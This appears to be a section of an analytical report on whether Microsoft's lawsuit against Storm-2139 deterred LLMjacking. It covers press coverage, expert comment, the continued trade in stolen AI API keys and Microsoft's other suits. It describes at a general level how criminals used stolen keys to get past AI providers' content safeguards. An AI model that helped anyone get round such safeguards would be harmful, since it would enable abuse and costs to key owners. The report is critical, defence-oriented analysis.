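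## How the press and security commentators judged the suit

Few people who wrote about the lawsuit asked whether it would deter anyone. Most news reports repeated Microsoft's account, and the security specialists they quoted talked mainly about protecting keys. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who has written about security for decades, gave the bluntest verdict in a single sentence.

### News reports that relayed Microsoft

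Dark Reading's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use*, a brief on the January announcement, drew on Microsoft and the unsealed complaint. Its headline wrongly names Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, when the defendants allegedly used the Azure OpenAI Service. In February, SC Media's *Microsoft continues cracks down on global generative AI cybercrime network* summarised a CyberScoop article that relied on Microsoft's post and court filings. The three outlets' reports therefore amounted to little more than one source.

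Some press reports changed details of Microsoft's account. Microsoft had referred only to "potential" criminal investigations of the Illinois and Florida suspects. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* called the investigations "pending", and CSO Online's *Microsoft files lawsuit against LLMjacking gang that bypassed AI safeguards* called them "ongoing". An article in Information Security Buzz described Microsoft as "prosecuting threat actors", although a company cannot bring a criminal prosecution in an American federal court.

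These slips all make the suit sound more threatening than it was. That may have helped Microsoft, since exaggerated fears of the consequences can deter people. But the articles are not independent evidence that the police had taken up the case.

### Schneier, Axios and CyberScoop

In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, Schneier (2025) wrote, "Not sure this will matter in the end, but it's a positive move." He called the scheme sophisticated and quoted a report from the technology site Ars Technica on how the relay worked, but gave no reasons for his doubt. He may have meant that the defendants would escape, that others would replace them, or both. He wrote on 13 January, three days after the case became public, when all ten defendants were still John Does, so he could not have taken into account the names that Microsoft published in February.

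A reader signing as "Steve" was harsher, calling the suit "lawsuit as performance art" in a comment below Schneier's post. The commenter objected that Microsoft did not know whom it was suing, but the company named four people less than seven weeks later. Another anonymous reader wondered whether Microsoft was covering up its own mistakes. Neither offered evidence, and their comments deserve little weight.

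Axios's reporter wrote that protections against misuse "only work when the technological and legal systems can effectively enforce them". This gave a reason for Microsoft to go to court, but the reporter did not say that doing so had worked. The article put the publication of the lawyers' personal details under the heading "Yes, but", treating it as a drawback of the seizure, whereas Microsoft had counted it among the signs of success.

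Derek B. Johnson came closest among the reporters to endorsing Microsoft's reading. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*, he wrote that the court action "appears to have spurred some panic within the group". He based this on screenshots Microsoft had supplied. His claim was weaker than the company's, because people can panic without stopping what they are doing.

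One of the emails he quoted suggests that sales continued. "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything," the sender told Microsoft's lawyers. "These guys do." The sender said a Discord chat server, allegedly run by the defendant in the United Kingdom, was offering Azure access for more than $100. A second email said the same man "is using and selling Azure", also in the present tense. Both senders wrote because of the lawsuit, so if they were right, someone was still selling after the seizure. The senders may have had a grudge, and Microsoft has not confirmed their claims. But Microsoft cited the same kind of messages as evidence of deterrence, so these emails should also count as evidence that sales continued.

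### What the specialists talked about

Information Security Buzz quoted the experts Elad Luz of Oasis Security and Patrick Tiquet of Keeper Security. Both recommended protecting credentials, and their companies sell ways to do it. Neither said whether the lawsuit would deter anyone. Lalit Choda, whose firm trains people in the same field, drew a similar lesson from the case. Choda wrote in *Microsoft Azure OpenAI Abuse 2025* that a thief with an API key can spend the owner's money and damage the owner's reputation.

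Luz said people usually bought stolen access to get erotic chats, pornographic images or other material that a provider would forbid, rather than to save money. They expected the provider to ask questions if they signed up themselves. He thought they would pay extra for keys belonging to companies with permission to loosen the filters. If he is right, these customers have no legitimate supplier to go back to, so a lawsuit could only make them give up the material or find another illicit source.

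He also described the thieves' usage as "a drop in the sea" compared with the legitimate traffic on a busy customer's account. A reseller who keeps the volume low may therefore go unnoticed for a long time. This weakens the threat of a lawsuit, since Microsoft can't sue over misuse that nobody has detected.

Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* discusses the legal strategy more fully, but from Microsoft's perspective. It refers to "our operating systems and applications" and describes the company's lawsuits against malware as a "strategy of disruption". It explains how the suits work but is not an outside opinion on whether they are effective.

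### The case after February 2025

There is little public record of the lawsuit after the amended complaint. Choda's timeline, on a page updated on 29 September 2026, ends with the naming of the four defendants on 27 February 2025 and still describes the criminal referrals as in preparation. Law360 lists only one news story for the case, dated 10 January 2025. It also gives the defendants as "Does 4-10", although Microsoft originally sued ten. The range may be shorter because names replaced some of the placeholders, but it doesn't show whether or how the case ended.

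Neither Microsoft nor these outlets have reported a default, a judgment or a dismissal. The court could have entered any of these unnoticed, because civil cases against foreign defendants who don't appear rarely make news once the website is gone. But Microsoft would have good reason to publicise a judgment if it wanted the case to deter people.

Microsoft's earlier suit against Thallium, a North Korean espionage group, is a rough guide to how long such cases take. It began in the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in December 2019. A magistrate judge recommended a default judgment in November 2020, and nobody objected. The judge adopted the recommendation in April 2021, about 16 months after the suit began, according to the order in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021). The Storm-2139 case is now almost two years old, although Microsoft restarted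 part of the process when it revised its complaint, and serving papers on people in four countries can be slow.

In a default judgment, the court would find only that the accusations were legally sufficient, without testing whether they are true as a trial would. Microsoft would still have a final ruling to cite, which it did not have when it claimed a powerful deterrent effect.

### LLMjacking since the suit

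The wider trade in stolen AI access did not obviously pause when the case became public. CSO Online reported that the security company Sysdig had seen LLMjackers target DeepSeek R1, a Chinese AI model, within days of its release on 20 January 2025, ten days after Microsoft's announcement. Sysdig also found more than a dozen proxy servers using stolen credentials for several services, including Azure. Some of these servers may have been running before the announcement, but the people adding DeepSeek were evidently still putting work into the business.

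By late 2026, stolen keys were also powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums, according to findings by the security company Bitsight reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). The owner of the key pays for an AI system that looks for other people to attack.

Google's investigation, published in November 2026, drew on break-ins at customers of several cloud and AI providers. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and Sugue listed finance, retail, technology and transport among the industries affected. Early in 2025, CSO Online could cite only researchers' estimates that an attack on the most advanced models might cost over $100,000 a day. Google later reported actual charges above that level. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports total bills of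 up to $1 million.

Resellers were also still in business. The security engineer Marc David (2026), who discussed Google's findings on his blog ByteSizedSecurity, described Jet Night, a service that offered unlimited AI use for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Microsoft accused Storm-2139 of running broadly the same kind of business. Jet Night's price also complicates Luz's explanation of demand, since a cheap unlimited plan should appeal to people with ordinary uses for AI.

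If lawsuits had scared many resellers out of the market, one might expect stolen access to become scarcer and more expensive. A flat $60 a month does not seem to include a large premium for legal risk. But the comparison with the $100 offer on Discord is rough. The services differed, it is unclear from the emails how much usage $100 bought, and a cheap plan may attract customers and then not provide the promised access.

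These reports show that LLMjacking continued, but they don't measure how much of it occurred each year. Companies use far more AI than they did in 2024, so there are more keys to steal and each can run up a bigger bill. Google's investigators also see only the victims who call for help, and those victims probably have unusually large losses. The suit could have deterred some resellers while others entered the trade. It could also have reduced abuse of Microsoft's image service, which none of these reports separates from other abuse. Still, the reports make it hard to believe that one lawsuit discouraged the trade as a whole.

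### What happened after Microsoft's other suits

Microsoft has sued many other groups, and the results depend a good deal on who the groups were and whether police became involved. The table is based mainly on the company's own list of operations.

| Target | Type of group | What Microsoft obtained | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thallium, now called Emerald Sleet | North Korean state | 50 web domains, then a default judgment | Continued seizures under a court monitor |
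| Star Blizzard | Russian state | 66 domains, alongside action by the US Department of Justice | Microsoft still reported activity in September 2026 |
| Storm-1152 | For profit | Sites selling fake Microsoft accounts | Fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% |
| Fake ONNX | For profit | 240 domains | Prison sentences in Egypt |
| RaccoonO365 | For profit | 338 domains | Arrests in Nigeria |
| EvilTokens | For profit | 50 websites | Two arrests in the UK |
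| Storm-2139 | For profit, by Microsoft's account | A website central to the operation | No publicly known arrest or judgment |

The state-backed groups mostly carried on. Microsoft itself described Star Blizzard as undeterred in 2024. NK News, a specialist outlet on North Korea, said the benefit of the Thallium judgment was unclear. The main practical benefit seems to have been the continuing arrangement with the court monitor. A similar arrangement for Mint Sandstorm, an Iranian group, is still running more than seven years after the first seizure, and another against a Chinese group lasted until June 2025. Microsoft would probably not have needed such long arrangements if the first court order had deterred the hackers.

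That is weak evidence about Storm-2139, though, because a government hacker has an employer who wants the work done and can offer protection from foreign courts. Someone selling access to an image generator has no such employer and can quit if the money no longer justifies the legal risk.

Storm-1152 is a closer comparison. This Vietnam-based business created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and Microsoft publicly named three people it believed were behind it. According to a Microsoft article about the investigation, an analyst noticed the accounts and suspected a common source, while a separate team was tracking automated attempts to beat the company's sign-up checks. Microsoft could therefore measure sign-ups before and after it acted.

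The 60% fall in sign-ups does not show that anyone was deterred. Sign-ups would have dropped once the sellers lost their websites, even if no one was afraid. The group also kept going after Microsoft named its alleged operators, and in July 2024 Microsoft went back to court over new infrastructure the group had tried to set up.

The consequences were much more serious where police made arrests. When Microsoft announced its action in the Fake ONNX case in November 2024, it named an Egyptian man, Abanoub Nady. He was among the members later sentenced to prison in Egypt and fined about $30,000. His case is the best example of what Microsoft presumably hoped to achieve by naming the Storm-2139 defendants and referring suspects to the authorities. But a criminal court imposed the sentences, and prison would have stopped Nady from running the service whether or not it frightened him.

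That case also didn't end the trade in phishing kits, the ready-made tools for stealing passwords that Fake ONNX sold. RaccoonO365, which also sold them, kept growing and even added an AI-powered product before Microsoft acted against it ten months later. Tycoon 2FA, another competitor, was sending tens of millions of malicious emails a month before Microsoft and police forces seized 330 of its domains in early 2026. EvilTokens was active that summer, after the Egyptian sentences and the Nigerian arrests. Some criminals may have quit unnoticed after seeing what happened to their competitors, but enough others were willing to take the risk that the trade continued.

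Microsoft has also claimed less for its results in more recent descriptions of its work. It now says in the introduction to its timeline of operations that disruption is "often continuous, not one-and-done" and that it forces criminals to rebuild "at greater risk and expense". In the Storm-2139 entry on its fuller list, Microsoft claims to have raised costs for people trying to exploit new technologies, but doesn't mention deterrence. The evidence supports this claim better than the earlier one about deterrence.

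### Other companies' lawsuits

Lawsuits by AI providers against people who misuse their models still seem uncommon. In 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued a user who was already facing criminal charges. In the Storm-2139 case, by contrast, Microsoft sued first and then prepared criminal referrals. Any deterrent effect of xAI's lawsuit is hard to separate from that of the criminal charges.

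In June 2025 Meta brought a related case against the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, an app for making fake nude images of people without their consent. Meta wanted to stop the company from advertising on its platforms, and the case did not concern misuse of Meta's own AI models. It shows that a platform can sue the businesses selling such tools even when the images come from someone else's software.

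Google has used much the same legal method as Microsoft against BadBox 2.0, a network of infected devices used for advertising fraud. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Google's injuries were irreparable partly because the defendants probably "would not comply with a judgment for money damages". That finding helped Google get an order against the network's infrastructure. It also gives some reason to doubt that such lawsuits deter, because it suggests the defendants were likely to ignore the court.
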